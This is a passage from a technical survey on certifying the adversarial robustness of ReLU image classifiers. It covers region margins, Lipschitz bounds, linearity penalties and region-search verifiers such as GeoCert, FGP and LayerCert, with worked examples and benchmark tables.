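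While the first ReLU is off, $g = 2 - x_1$ and the gradient has norm 1. Beyond the line $z_1 = 0$, $g = 7 - 4x_1 - 4x_2$ and the gradient has norm 5.66. The nearest point where this function reaches zero is $(0.875, 0.875)$, so the robust radius is $7/5.66 = 1.237$. The local decision margin overstates this radius by more than 60%.

| Perturbation size $\varepsilon$ | Worst lead by the linear formula | True worst lead |
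|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 1.3 | 0.7 | −0.35 |

The formula is still correct at $\varepsilon = 1.05$, even though the ball already extends into the steeper region. The ball enters that region near $(0.6, 0.8)$, while the worst perturbation inside the first region points towards $(1, 0)$. The steeper region doesn't contain the worst point until $\varepsilon = 1.074$. From there, the formula's error grows by 4.66 per unit of $\varepsilon$.

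### The error with one hidden layer

For a network with one hidden layer, the error has an exact expression. Let $g(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j(x)) + \beta$ be the predicted class's score minus a rival class's score, where $z_j(x) = \langle w_j, x\rangle + b_j$ and $v_j$ is the difference between neuron $j$'s outgoing weights to the two classes. Let $d_j = |z_j(x)|/\|w_j\|_q$ be the distance at which neuron $j$ can first switch, and let its overshoot $o_j(\delta)$ be the amount by which its input has passed zero at $x+\delta$, or zero if it hasn't switched.

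The linear formula keeps every neuron in the state it has at $x$. If a neuron was on and its input drops to $-0.3$, the formula uses an output of $-0.3$, but the real output is 0. If the neuron was off and its input rises to 0.3, the formula uses 0, but the real output is 0.3. In both cases the real output is larger by exactly the overshoot, so for any perturbation

$$g(x+\delta) = g(x) + \langle \nabla g(x), \delta\rangle + \sum_j v_j\, o_j(\delta).$$

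A perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ moves the input of neuron $j$ by at most $\varepsilon\|w_j\|_q$, and reaching zero uses up $d_j\|w_j\|_q$ of this, which leaves an overshoot of at most $\|w_j\|_q \max(0, \varepsilon - d_j)$. Hence

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} g(x+\delta) \;\ge\; g(x) - \varepsilon\|\nabla g(x)\|_q - \sum_j |v_j|\,\|w_j\|_q \max(0, \varepsilon - d_j).$$

For $\varepsilon \le d_B$, the sum is zero and the bound is the exact formula for a single region.

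In the example at $\varepsilon = 1.2$, only the first ReLU can switch. Its weight row has norm 5, its outgoing weight is $-1$ and its switching distance is 1, so the bound is $2 - 1.2 - 5 \cdot 0.2 = -0.2$. This is sound, since the true value is 0.21, but too loose to prove that the prediction holds. The bound subtracts both the worst linear change, which occurs in the direction $(1,0)$, and the worst overshoot, which occurs in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, although no single perturbation achieves both. With hundreds of neurons that switch in different directions, this looseness grows. Even so, the bound stays positive up to $\varepsilon = 7/6 \approx 1.167$, so it certifies a larger radius than the region margin of 1.

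Overshoots are never negative, so a neuron with a positive $v_j$ can only increase the lead when it switches. Leaving the region is therefore dangerous only when neurons with negative $v_j$, which favour the rival, switch, and the sum needs to include only those neurons. If the first ReLU in the example counted for class 1, so that $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - 2$, the nearest point on the decision boundary would be $(2, -0.25)$, at a distance of 2.02. The linear formula would still give 2, which slightly underestimates the distance.

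### Deeper networks

With more layers, the switching distances become unreliable. Suppose the example network passes $g$ to another ReLU. The affine function at $(0,0)$ puts this neuron's boundary on the line $x_1 = 2$, at a distance of 2. The true boundary follows that line only as far as $(2, -0.25)$, where it meets the boundary of the first ReLU. It then turns and runs along $x_1 + x_2 = 1.75$, which passes about 1.237 from the origin. At $\varepsilon = 1.3$, the one-layer formula would therefore wrongly rule out a switch by this neuron.

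A neuron whose row is zero is a more extreme case, because its computed distance is infinite. At $(0,0)$, a second-layer ReLU that receives $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - 0.5$ is such a neuron, but it turns on when $z_1 = 0.5$, at a distance of 1.1.

A sound bound for a deep network must therefore track how far each neuron's input can be from its affine prediction. Let $E^{(l)}_j$ bound this difference for neuron $j$ of layer $l$, with $E^{(1)}_j = 0$, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the neuron is on at $x$ and 0 if it is off. Then one can take

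$$E^{(l+1)}_k = \sum_j |W^{(l+1)}_{kj}| \Big( s_j E^{(l)}_j + \max\big(0,\; \varepsilon\|V^{(l)}_j\|_q + E^{(l)}_j - |z^{(l)}_j(x)|\big)\Big).$$

The error $E^{(l)}_j$ enters the bound twice, because neurons that are on pass it to the next layer and because it lets neurons switch before the perturbation reaches their computed distance. The bound uses absolute weights, so errors of opposite sign don't cancel, and it can grow quickly with depth even when the real error doesn't.

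### Why a small gradient at the data point isn't enough

The overshoot terms don't depend on the gradient at $x$, so a network can have a tiny gradient at every data point and still change its prediction just outside the region margin. Lowering the gradient norm increases $d_D$, but it doesn't certify robustness beyond $d_B$.

*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an extreme example of this. It puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary network to round each pixel value to a multiple of 1/255, with narrow linear ramps in place of the jumps between steps. Two ReLUs per ramp can reproduce this function exactly, so the result is still a ReLU network. If the ramps lie halfway between the levels, every 8-bit image sits on flat steps, where the gradient is zero and the local decision margin is infinite. But the rounding leaves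 8-bit images unchanged, so any 8-bit adversarial example for the original network also fools the new one. The region margin does reflect the problem, since it is below $1/510 \approx 0.002$ in $l_\infty$.

Goodfellow used this construction to criticize CLEVER, a method that samples gradients at random points around an input and extrapolates from them to estimate the largest gradient nearby. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that a sample lands on one falls towards zero, and CLEVER then gives the network a high robustness score. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues that random sampling is likely to escape a region of masked gradients. That's plausible when the flat area is small, but not when the function is flat almost everywhere.

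Training can unintentionally produce a milder version of the same problem. According to Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, defences that minimize the gradient norm at the training points lead to sharp curvature near those points. The local gradient then gives little information about the worst perturbation, and stronger attacks succeed where one-step attacks fail.

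This objection also applies to the cross-Lipschitz penalty of Hein and Andriushchenko. The penalty adds the squared norms of the differences between class gradients to the training loss, but it is computed only at the training points, and their guarantee depends on gradients throughout a ball. On CIFAR-10, attacks on their 32-layer residual network needed perturbations two to three times larger to succeed when it was trained with the penalty than with weight decay or dropout. They had no lower bounds for networks that deep. For networks with one hidden layer, where they could compute guarantees, the penalty significantly improved those guarantees on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10.

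Croce and colleagues consider the local decision margin $d_D$ a good proxy for the distance to the decision boundary in training, even when $d_D$ exceeds $d_B$, because the gradient norm estimates the local Lipschitz constant. This constant is the largest rate at which the score difference changes near $x$. The quality of the proxy depends on how much steeper the neighbouring regions are.

### Penalties on local linearity

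Another approach is to penalize the error of the linear approximation directly. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure it for the training loss $\ell$ as

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \langle \delta, \nabla \ell(x)\rangle\big|.$$

It follows that the loss changes by at most $|\langle\delta, \nabla\ell(x)\rangle| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$ under any allowed perturbation. Their training objective penalizes both terms.

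For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the same quantity applied to the score difference $g$ instead of the loss is the largest absolute value of $\sum_j v_j o_j(\delta)$. In the $l_2$ example at $\varepsilon = 1.2$ it equals 1, the same as the overshoot charge, because only one neuron can switch. With the exact $\gamma$, $g(x) - \varepsilon\|\nabla g(x)\|_q - \gamma$ would be a valid lower bound on the lead. But Qin and colleagues estimate the maximum by gradient ascent, which can miss it, so their estimate is a lower bound on the error, and a certificate requires an upper bound. They also replace ReLU with softplus, $\log(1+e^x)$, because their argument assumes a smooth loss, so their networks have no linear regions.

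The penalty does make attacks more informative. Qin and colleagues first examined ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with $l_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255. They found that $\gamma$ was around 10 when the training attack took one or two gradient steps, and around 0.1 when it took four or more. Training with weak attacks had therefore produced a loss surface on which gradient-based attacks struggle to find the adversarial examples that still exist.

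They then compared the two training methods on a wide residual network with 28 layers. The adversarially trained network was 56.8% accurate under a weak attack but only 48.8% accurate under their strongest attack. The network trained with the linearity penalty was less accurate under the weak attack, at 54.2%, but more accurate under the strongest one, at 51.1%. Training with the penalty also took fewer attack steps, which made it five times faster on ImageNet, a much larger image dataset.

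This matters most when models are trained with attacks that take little compute. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) cites earlier work showing that single-step adversarial training can reach a degenerate optimum, where a linear function doesn't reliably approximate the loss. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes the linearity error to prevent catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during single-step training. Both papers concern robustness against attacks. A small estimated $\gamma$ is evidence, but not proof, that a gradient-based attack has come close to the worst case.

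### Bounding the gradient over the whole ball

The theorem of Hein and Andriushchenko applies beyond a single region because it uses the largest gradient in a ball of any radius $R$, but this makes its guarantee loose. In the example, a ball with $R$ slightly above 1 reaches the steep region, and the largest gradient norm jumps from 1 to 5.66, so the theorem guarantees only $2/5.66 = 0.35$. The best choice is $R = 1$, which again gives the region margin.

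The theorem is loose because it applies the steepest gradient to the whole path from $x$, although the path is steep only at the end. Let $L(t)$ be the largest gradient norm within distance $t$ of $x$. Keeping the integral from the proof instead gives

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon} g(x+\delta) \ge g(x) - \int_0^\varepsilon L(t)\,dt.$$

In the example, the lead then falls by 1 per unit of distance up to the boundary and by 5.66 per unit after it, so it remains positive up to a distance of $1 + 1/5.66 = 1.177$.

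| Method at $(0,0)$, $l_2$ norm | Radius | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient over the whole input space | 0.35 | yes |
| Region margin | 1 | yes |
| Largest gradient over the best ball | 1 | yes |
| Overshoot formula | 1.167 | yes |
| Integral of the largest gradient | 1.177 | yes |
| Exact robust radius | 1.237 | yes |
| Gradient at the point only | 2 | no |

Hein and Andriushchenko give a simple upper bound on the largest gradient over a ball for a network with one hidden layer. The squared gradient norm is a sum over pairs of neurons. Their bound includes a positive term if both neurons could be on somewhere in the ball, and a negative term only if both are on throughout it. (They state the result for smooth activations; this is its limit for ReLUs.) They compared the resulting guarantees with those from a single constant for the whole input space, computed from the largest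 singular value of the weight matrix. On average, the global guarantees were 21% to 69% as large as the local ones on MNIST and 13% to 24% as large on CIFAR-10, depending on how they regularized the network. Their explanation is that a good classifier is nearly constant over large areas and changes sharply between classes, and a global constant reflects only the sharp changes.

Raghunathan and colleagues also bound the gradient over the whole ball, but they let every neuron take any state, even one that no input in the ball produces. The hard part of the bound then depends only on the weights, so one computation covers all images. They can also use the bound as a training penalty, and moving the steep regions away from the training points doesn't lower it. Their MNIST network had a test error of 4.2%, with a certificate that no $l_\infty$ attack of size 0.1 could raise it above 35%.

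The problem is much harder for deeper networks. Jordan and Dimakis (2020) proved in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* that the local Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient norm even for functions with kinks, if limits of nearby gradients are included at the kinks. They also note that backpropagation can return a wrong value exactly at a kink. For example, the function $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, but a standard library computes its slope at zero as 2. They show that for almost all weights this error doesn't affect the constant. But under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the $l_1$ or $l_\infty$ constant even to within a factor nearly proportional to the size of the network.

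Their exact method, LipMIP, encodes the forward and backward passes as a mixed-integer program, with a binary variable for the state of each ReLU. It takes exponential time in the worst case. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, compute an upper bound by semidefinite programming and give a test that can show when the bound is exact. These programs are intractable with hundreds of ReLUs, so Ebihara and colleagues first build a smaller network that behaves identically near the input.

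### How much steeper the other regions are

LipMIP makes it possible to measure how misleading sampled gradients are. Jordan and Dimakis trained small networks, with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, to tell ones from sevens on MNIST, and compared several estimates of the largest gradient over an $l_\infty$ ball of size 0.1 with the exact value:

| Method | Result | Error | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
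| Largest gradient at random points | lower bound | −42% | 0.33 |
| CLEVER | estimate | −37% | 21 |
| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 69 |
| Linear relaxation of LipMIP | upper bound | +39% | 0.23 |
| FastLip, which propagates bounds through the layers | upper bound | +63% | 0.002 |
| LipSDP, a semidefinite program | upper bound | +114% | 21 |
| Product of layer norms | upper bound | +213% | below 0.001 |

The steepest gradient in the ball was about 1.7 times the steepest that random sampling found, so a radius based on sampled gradients could be too large by the same factor. The provable bounds overestimate the steepest gradient, so they give radii that are safe but too small. On networks for a synthetic dataset, over a much larger set of inputs relative to the data, the bound from the linear relaxation was 362% too high and the one from LipSDP was 39% too high.

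In a separate experiment on synthetic data, the exact constant grew during training under every scheme that Jordan and Dimakis tried. To their surprise, a penalty on squared weights led to a larger constant than no penalty. One-step adversarial training kept the constant smallest.

Before training, the gradient norm at one point can be much closer to the largest gradient norm over the whole input space. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) studies wide networks with random Gaussian weights and no constant terms. For $l_p$ perturbations with $p \ge 2$, which includes $l_2$ and $l_\infty$, the gradient norm at any fixed point matches the largest one up to a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(eL)}$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers. For ten hidden layers, this factor is about 1.8 times a constant.

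For $p < 2$, the gradient at one point can greatly underestimate the effect of a perturbation that leaves the region. At a fixed point, the gradient of such a network resembles a vector of independent Gaussian numbers. If it has 784 entries of unit variance, its Euclidean length is about 28, but its largest entry, which limits the effect of an $l_1$ perturbation within the region, is only a little over 3. Dirksen and colleagues show that the $l_1$ Lipschitz constant scales with the length, so somewhere in the input space the gradient concentrates much of its length on a single coordinate. An $l_1$ attacker who can reach such a place can change the output far more by changing one pixel than the gradient at the starting point suggests.

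These results don't show that the linear formula holds beyond the region, even for $l_2$ and $l_\infty$, because the gradient can change direction between regions without changing its norm. They also don't cover trained networks, which Dirksen and colleagues leave to future work. Training fits the network at particular points, and a gradient penalty can lower the gradient norm at those points without lowering it nearby.

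## Extending the guarantee into neighbouring regions

When the region margin $d_B$ is smaller than the local decision margin $d_D$, the single-region theorem certifies only $d_B$. The region across the nearest boundary has its own affine function, so one can repeat the calculation there. Once the searched regions cover a ball around the input and the prediction stays the same throughout the ball, its radius is certified.

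### Crossing the nearest boundary

Croce and colleagues sketch such a search in the appendix to their paper. For an input $x$, it works as follows:

1. Compute the distance from $x$ to each hyperplane that bounds its region, within the limits on pixel values, and sort the hyperplanes by distance. The smallest distance is the lower bound $l$.
2. Compute the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary inside the region. This is the upper bound $u$, or infinity if the region contains no decision boundary.
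3. If $l < u$, cross the nearest hyperplane. Flip the entry of its neuron in the matrix $\Sigma$, and recompute the rows $V$ and constants $a$ of the later layers.
4. Compute the distance from $x$ to the decision boundary inside the new region. If it is smaller than $u$, it becomes the new $u$.
5. Add the new region's hyperplanes to the sorted list, and set $l$ to the distance of the nearest one not yet crossed. If $u \le l$, the robust radius is $u$. Otherwise, return to step 3.

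Every distance starts from $x$, not from the point where the search entered the region. In the example network at $(0,0)$, the search needs one crossing in the $l_2$ norm:

| Region | Lead of class 1 | Nearest point on the decision boundary | $u$ | $l$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ReLU off, second on | $2 - x_1$ | $(2, -0.25)$ | 2.016 | 1 |
| Both on | $7 - 4x_1 - 4x_2$ | $(0.875, 0.875)$ | 1.237 | 4 |

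The first $u$ is slightly larger than $d_D = 2$ because the nearest point on the decision hyperplane, $(2,0)$, lies outside the region. After the crossing, the only remaining hyperplane is the second ReLU's, at distance 4, so no unsearched region is closer than 4 and 1.237 is exact.

Croce and colleagues mention that a full version must distinguish several cases. For example, the second ReLU's hyperplane bounds both regions in the table, but crossing it leads to a different region from each, so the list must store each hyperplane together with the region it came from. In a deeper network, a hyperplane of the new region may also pass closer to $x$ than the boundary the search has just crossed. The part of the hyperplane that is closer lies outside the new region, so $l$ can keep its old value.

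### What five neighbours gain

Croce and colleagues stop after at most five neighbouring regions and compare the resulting bounds with those from a convex relaxation. The table shows average certified $l_2$ radii for networks with 1,024 hidden units, all trained with their maximum margin regularizer (MMR), the penalty that enlarges the regions. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small images of clothing.

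| Dataset and hidden layers | One region | Up to five neighbours | Convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

On the traffic signs, the single region gave the exact radius for nearly every image, so searching neighbouring regions could add little. On MNIST with one hidden layer, searching them closed only about 15% of the gap to the relaxation. Crossing five boundaries can raise the lower bound at most to the distance of the sixth-nearest boundary, and with 1,024 neurons many boundaries can lie at almost the same distance.

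A relaxation can extend the guarantee past region boundaries because it lets neurons switch inside the ball and bounds how much the switches can change the scores. In the example, the first ReLU's input ranges from $-5-5\varepsilon$ to $-5+5\varepsilon$ over an $l_2$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon > 1$ this interval contains zero, and the relaxation replaces the ReLU's graph on it with the triangle between the graph and the straight line joining its endpoints. The smallest lead over all points of the triangle stays positive up to $\varepsilon = 1.190$, which is above the region margin of 1 but below the exact value of 1.237.

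One crossing is enough to beat the relaxation here because only one neuron can switch. With hundreds of neurons that can switch, the relaxation still handles each neuron once, while the search has to handle their combinations. Croce and colleagues used the relaxation for their main results because its bounds were better, and kept the region-based bound as the basis for training.

### GeoCert

Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019), in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, developed this kind of search into a complete algorithm called GeoCert. The inputs that the network assigns to the same class as $x$ form a union of polytopes, which are the linear regions cut off where they meet the decision boundary. The robust radius is the radius of the largest ball around $x$ that fits inside this union.

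Fitting a ball into an arbitrary union of polytopes can be very hard. Jordan and colleagues construct $k$ polytopes in $n$ dimensions, each with only two constraints, such that the boundary of their union has at least on the order of $k^{n-1}$ convex pieces. Linear regions are easier because they form a polyhedral complex, in which any two polytopes that touch share a common face. The boundary of their union therefore consists of whole facets (the flat sides of the polytopes), and there are at most as many facets as constraints in total.

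The proof adds the neurons one at a time. A neuron in the first layer cuts the space along a hyperplane, and the pieces on either side share that cut as a face. A neuron in a later layer cuts each existing region along a different hyperplane. Since the neuron's input is a continuous function of $x$, the cuts in two adjacent regions meet on the face between them, so the pieces still meet along shared faces. For almost all weights, exactly one ReLU switches at each facet between two regions.

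GeoCert keeps the facets in a priority queue, a list that always returns the entry with the smallest value:

1. Put the facets of the region that contains $x$ into the queue, ordered by their distance from $x$.
2. Take out the nearest facet. If it lies on the decision boundary, return its distance as the robust radius.
3. Otherwise, open the region on the other side unless the search has already opened it, add its facets to the queue, and return to step 2.

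In the example, the queue starts with the first ReLU's facet at distance 1 and a decision facet at 2.016. GeoCert removes the ReLU's facet and finds a decision facet at 1.237 in the next region. It removes this facet next and stops.

The first decision facet to leave the queue is the nearest one, because facets leave the queue in order of distance. If a facet has not yet entered the queue, the straight line from $x$ to its nearest point $y$ starts in an opened region and must leave the opened regions through a facet in the queue. The crossing point is no farther from $x$ than $y$ is, so the queue always contains a facet at least as near as any that the search will find later. The distance to the nearest facet in the queue is also a certified radius at every moment, so stopping GeoCert early still gives a guarantee.

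Most of the computation goes into finding the distances to the facets. Computing the distance to a hyperplane takes one division, but the nearest point on the hyperplane may lie outside the facet. For each facet, GeoCert therefore solves a linear program in the $l_1$ and $l_\infty$ norms, or a quadratic program with linear constraints in $l_2$. A region can have as many facets as the network has ReLUs.

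Finding an adversarial example reduces this work, because the search can then ignore everything farther from $x$ than the example. Jordan and colleagues find one quickly by running a gradient-based attack from several random starting points and then bisecting the line back to $x$. The search then skips a neuron if its hyperplane misses the remaining box of inputs, which takes time proportional to the input dimension to check. It also skips any neuron that provably keeps its state throughout the box.

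### Ordering the search by potential

If GeoCert orders facets by distance, it has to open every region that intersects the ball of the robust radius. Many of these regions lie in directions where the network's lead is so large that the decision boundary can't be near. Jordan and colleagues therefore replace the distance of a point $y$ by the potential

$$\phi(y) = \|y - x\|_p + \min_{s \ne c} \frac{f_c(y) - f_s(y)}{L_s},$$

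where $L_s$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the lead over class $s$. The second term is the least distance that one must still travel from $y$ to reach the decision boundary.

The search remains exact. Moving a distance $t$ away from $x$ along a straight line adds $t$ to the first term and lowers the second by at most $t$, so the potential never decreases and the argument about the queue still holds. On a decision facet, the second term is zero, so the potential equals the distance from $x$.

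In the example, $L$ is the gradient norm in the steep region, 5.66. The potential at $(0,0)$ is $2/5.66 = 0.35$, so the search starts from the global Lipschitz bound. The first ReLU's facet has a potential of 1.237, attained at $(0.714, 0.714)$. The lower bound thus reaches the robust radius before the search opens a second region, because the gradient norm beyond the facet is exactly $L$. On a real network, $L_s$ is an overestimate, so the improvement is smaller.

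Jordan and colleagues counted the regions that GeoCert opened before finding the exact radius, averaged over 50 random MNIST images:

| Network | Task | Ordered by distance | Ordered by potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of 10, 50 and 10 ReLUs | ones against sevens | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Layers of 20 and 20 ReLUs | ones against sevens | 25.6 | 15.3 |
| Layers of 10, 50 and 10 ReLUs | all digits | 17.1 | 9.7 |
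| Layers of 20 and 20 ReLUs | all digits | 90.3 | 27.5 |

The potential's minimum over rival classes makes the problem for each facet non-convex, so GeoCert must solve one convex program per rival class.

On the network with two layers of 20 ReLUs that distinguishes ones from sevens, GeoCert took 21.9 seconds per image to compute the exact $l_2$ radius, while a mixed-integer solver took 5.8 seconds. Both found an average radius of 1.607. The bound-propagation method FastLip certified an average of 1.319 in 0.013 seconds.

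GeoCert did better when neither exact method had time to finish. On a network with three layers of 20 ReLUs and a limit of 300 seconds, it certified radii between 1.36 and 2.50 for the five images that Jordan and colleagues list, while the mixed-integer solver certified 1.0 or 2.0. Some of the difference arises because they ran the solver only at radii of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

### Fast Geometric Projections

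Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*, avoid the convex programs altogether. Their algorithm, FGP, uses the distance to the whole hyperplane in place of the distance to the facet. It answers whether the prediction is constant within a given radius $\varepsilon$:

1. Start with the region that contains $x$.
2. If a decision hyperplane of the region is nearer than $\varepsilon$, evaluate the network at the hyperplane's nearest point to $x$. If the prediction there differs from the one at $x$, or the point lies on the true decision boundary, return "not robust". Otherwise, return "unknown".
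3. If no decision hyperplane is that near, add to a queue every region that one can reach by flipping a neuron whose hyperplane is nearer than $\varepsilon$, unless the search has already seen that region.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each region in the queue. If the queue runs empty, return "robust".

The hyperplane contains the facet, so it is never farther from $x$ than the facet is. FGP may therefore visit regions that the ball doesn't reach, and even activation patterns that no input produces, but an answer of "robust" is still a proof. Suppose that some point $p$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ has a different prediction. Every boundary that the straight line from $x$ to $p$ crosses is also within $\varepsilon$, so FGP would follow the line to the region where it crosses the decision boundary, and there it would return "not robust" or "unknown". An answer of "not robust" comes with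 an adversarial example.

FGP returns "unknown" when the nearest point on a decision hyperplane lies outside the region to which the hyperplane belongs. This happens in the variant of the example in which the first ReLU counts for class 1, so that $g = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - 2$. Beyond the first ReLU's boundary, $g = 2x_1 + 4x_2 - 3$, and the point on this decision hyperplane nearest to $(0,0)$ is $(0.3, 0.6)$, 0.67 away. But this point lies back in the first region, where class 1 leads by 1.7. FGP therefore returns "unknown" for every $\varepsilon$ above 1, while GeoCert would find the robust radius of 2.016, the distance from $(0,0)$ to $(2,-0.25)$, where the decision facet begins.

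Fromherz and colleagues reduce the number of such cases by continuing to search the queue after they reach an ambiguous decision hyperplane, in case they find a real adversarial example. On four MNIST networks with 100 images each, this cut the total number of unknown answers from 40 to 15. They also describe a variant that returns a certified radius by visiting the regions in order of distance. In the example above, it would return 1.

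They compared FGP with GeoCert at an $l_2$ radius of 0.25 on 100 test images per network, with a limit of 120 seconds per image. The MNIST networks had adversarial training and the Fashion-MNIST networks had MMR training:

| Network | FGP: median seconds | FGP: proved robust | FGP: undecided | GeoCert: median seconds | GeoCert: proved robust | GeoCert: undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 3 layers of 20 | 0.012 | 87 | 5 | 11 | 82 | 9 |
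| MNIST, 6 layers of 20 | 0.174 | 79 | 12 | 79 | 49 | 42 |
| MNIST, 9 layers of 20 | 7.4 | 44 | 40 | over 120 | 10 | 80 |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 40 | 6.7 | 54 | 40 | over 120 | 16 | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 4 layers of 200 | 0.025 | 81 | 5 | 55 | 45 | 41 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 20 layers of 100 | 0.057 | 86 | 7 | over 120 | 42 | 50 |

A mixed-integer solver timed out on every image for all but the first of these networks. Some of FGP's speed comes from computing its distances as dot products in batches on a GPU. The network's training matters just as much, since FGP was faster on an MMR-trained network with 2,000 ReLUs than on an adversarially trained one with 120.

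For $l_\infty$ perturbations of size 0.01, FGP was still much faster than GeoCert but returned "unknown" more often. The nearest point on a hyperplane is not always unique in this norm, and the one that FGP picks may not be adversarial. On the smallest MNIST network, FGP proved 94 images robust and left six undecided, while GeoCert proved 95 robust and found adversarial examples for the other five.

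Fromherz and colleagues also compared the certified $l_2$ radii of their variant with those of FastLin, a linear relaxation, on adversarially trained Fashion-MNIST networks. With four layers of 500 ReLUs, the search certified an average radius of 0.124 after 60 seconds, against FastLin's 0.078. With three layers of 1,000, the radii were 0.083 and 0.021. FastLin took less than two seconds. Croce and colleagues found the opposite, but they used networks trained to have few nearby boundaries and allowed the search only five neighbours. Neither kind of bound is always better, because a relaxation can be very loose on a network that was not trained for it, and a search needs time to get far beyond the first region.

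### Why the number of regions defeats the search

The examples so far have two inputs, which limits the number of regions. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) shows a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs that divides a square into 91 regions. Each ReLU contributes one line, and 20 lines can divide the plane into at most 211 regions. With 20 or more inputs, 20 hyperplanes can make $2^{20}$ regions, about a million, because every combination of on and off states can occur.

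Not all of these regions reach into a small ball. Suppose that 100 first-layer hyperplanes are at right angles to one another, each at a distance of $\varepsilon/3$ from $x$. An $l_2$ perturbation that switches $m$ of the neurons must have length at least $\sqrt{m}\,\varepsilon/3$, so a perturbation shorter than $\varepsilon$ can switch any set of up to eight neurons, but no more. There are about 200 billion ways to choose at most eight of the 100 neurons, and each choice gives a different region inside the ball.

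FGP does worse in this situation. The distance to a first-layer hyperplane is the same in every region, so if $k$ of these hyperplanes are nearer than $\varepsilon$, FGP must go through all $2^k$ combinations of their activation states ($2^{100}$ in the arrangement above) before it can return "robust".

Small networks can have far fewer regions than the worst case. Jordan and colleagues took a network with layers of 10, 50 and 10 ReLUs, enlarged $l_\infty$ balls around several images until each ball covered all valid images, and found at most 73 regions. But they had trained this network with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, and its first layer has only ten neurons.

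### Discarding many regions at once

Lim, Urtasun and Yumer (2020), in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness*, reduce GeoCert's computation by using the order of the layers. The first layer divides the input space into large regions, and each later layer subdivides the regions from the layer before. Their algorithm, LayerCert, searches the large regions in order of distance and subdivides each one only when the search reaches it. The convex programs for the large regions have fewer constraints, and LayerCert compares only regions that lie inside the same larger one. They prove that, when both algorithms order regions by distance, each convex program LayerCert solves can be matched to a distinct GeoCert program with at least as many constraints.

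The hierarchy also lets LayerCert use a relaxation to skip regions. Before subdividing a large region, it uses the relaxation to bound the class scores over the part inside the ball. If the bounds guarantee that the predicted class keeps its lead, LayerCert discards the region and all its subregions.

Lim and colleagues tested 12 networks that tell ones from sevens, with two to five layers of 10 to 50 ReLUs, on 100 images, measuring distance in the $l_\infty$ norm. With relaxations, LayerCert was about 3 to 10 times faster than GeoCert on average. For three layers of 20 ReLUs, the number of convex programs per image fell from 3,298 to 613, and the time from 212 seconds to 23. On the network with three layers of 50 ReLUs, every method reached the 1,800-second limit on at least one image.

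Searching region by region has since become a specialized tool. Xu and colleagues use it to list every region in a bounded area, which also makes it possible to check other properties of the network. The amount of computation depends on how many hyperplanes pass through that area. *FairProof* (2024), a method for certifying the fairness of confidential networks, computes its $l_2$ certificates with GeoCert's queue. For general exact verification, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes branch-and-bound as the approach of state-of-the-art verifiers. These programs split the problem recursively, for instance by whether a particular neuron is on or off, and apply a relaxation to each part, so one successful bound covers every region in that part.

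GeoCert is also no longer unusual in improving a radius step by step. In 2019, Jordan and colleagues pointed out that the standard method, testing one radius after another with an exact solver, could not reuse earlier computation. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses it across tests of successively smaller radii. Whenever the verifier proves that a combination of neuron states cannot produce a counterexample, later tests skip that combination.

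*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) also uses relaxations for $l_2$ balls, passing bounds from layer to layer without visiting regions. The feasibility of exact methods still depends on how many neurons can switch inside the ball. According to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), larger networks have too many of these unstable neurons for branch-and-bound to be feasible.

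## Measuring how large the regions are after ordinary training

A penalty that enlarges linear regions slows each training step and can lower accuracy, so it makes sense to check first whether a network's regions are too small for the perturbation size $\varepsilon$ that the guarantee should cover. The simplest check is to compute the region margin $d_B$ and the local decision margin $d_D$ at a sample of test inputs. If $d_D \le d_B$, the exact robust radius is known, and if $d_B \ge \varepsilon$, the linear formula determines whether the prediction is robust at $\varepsilon$. If few inputs meet either condition, the regions are too small for single-region guarantees, although another verifier may still succeed.

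### Region margins and distinct regions

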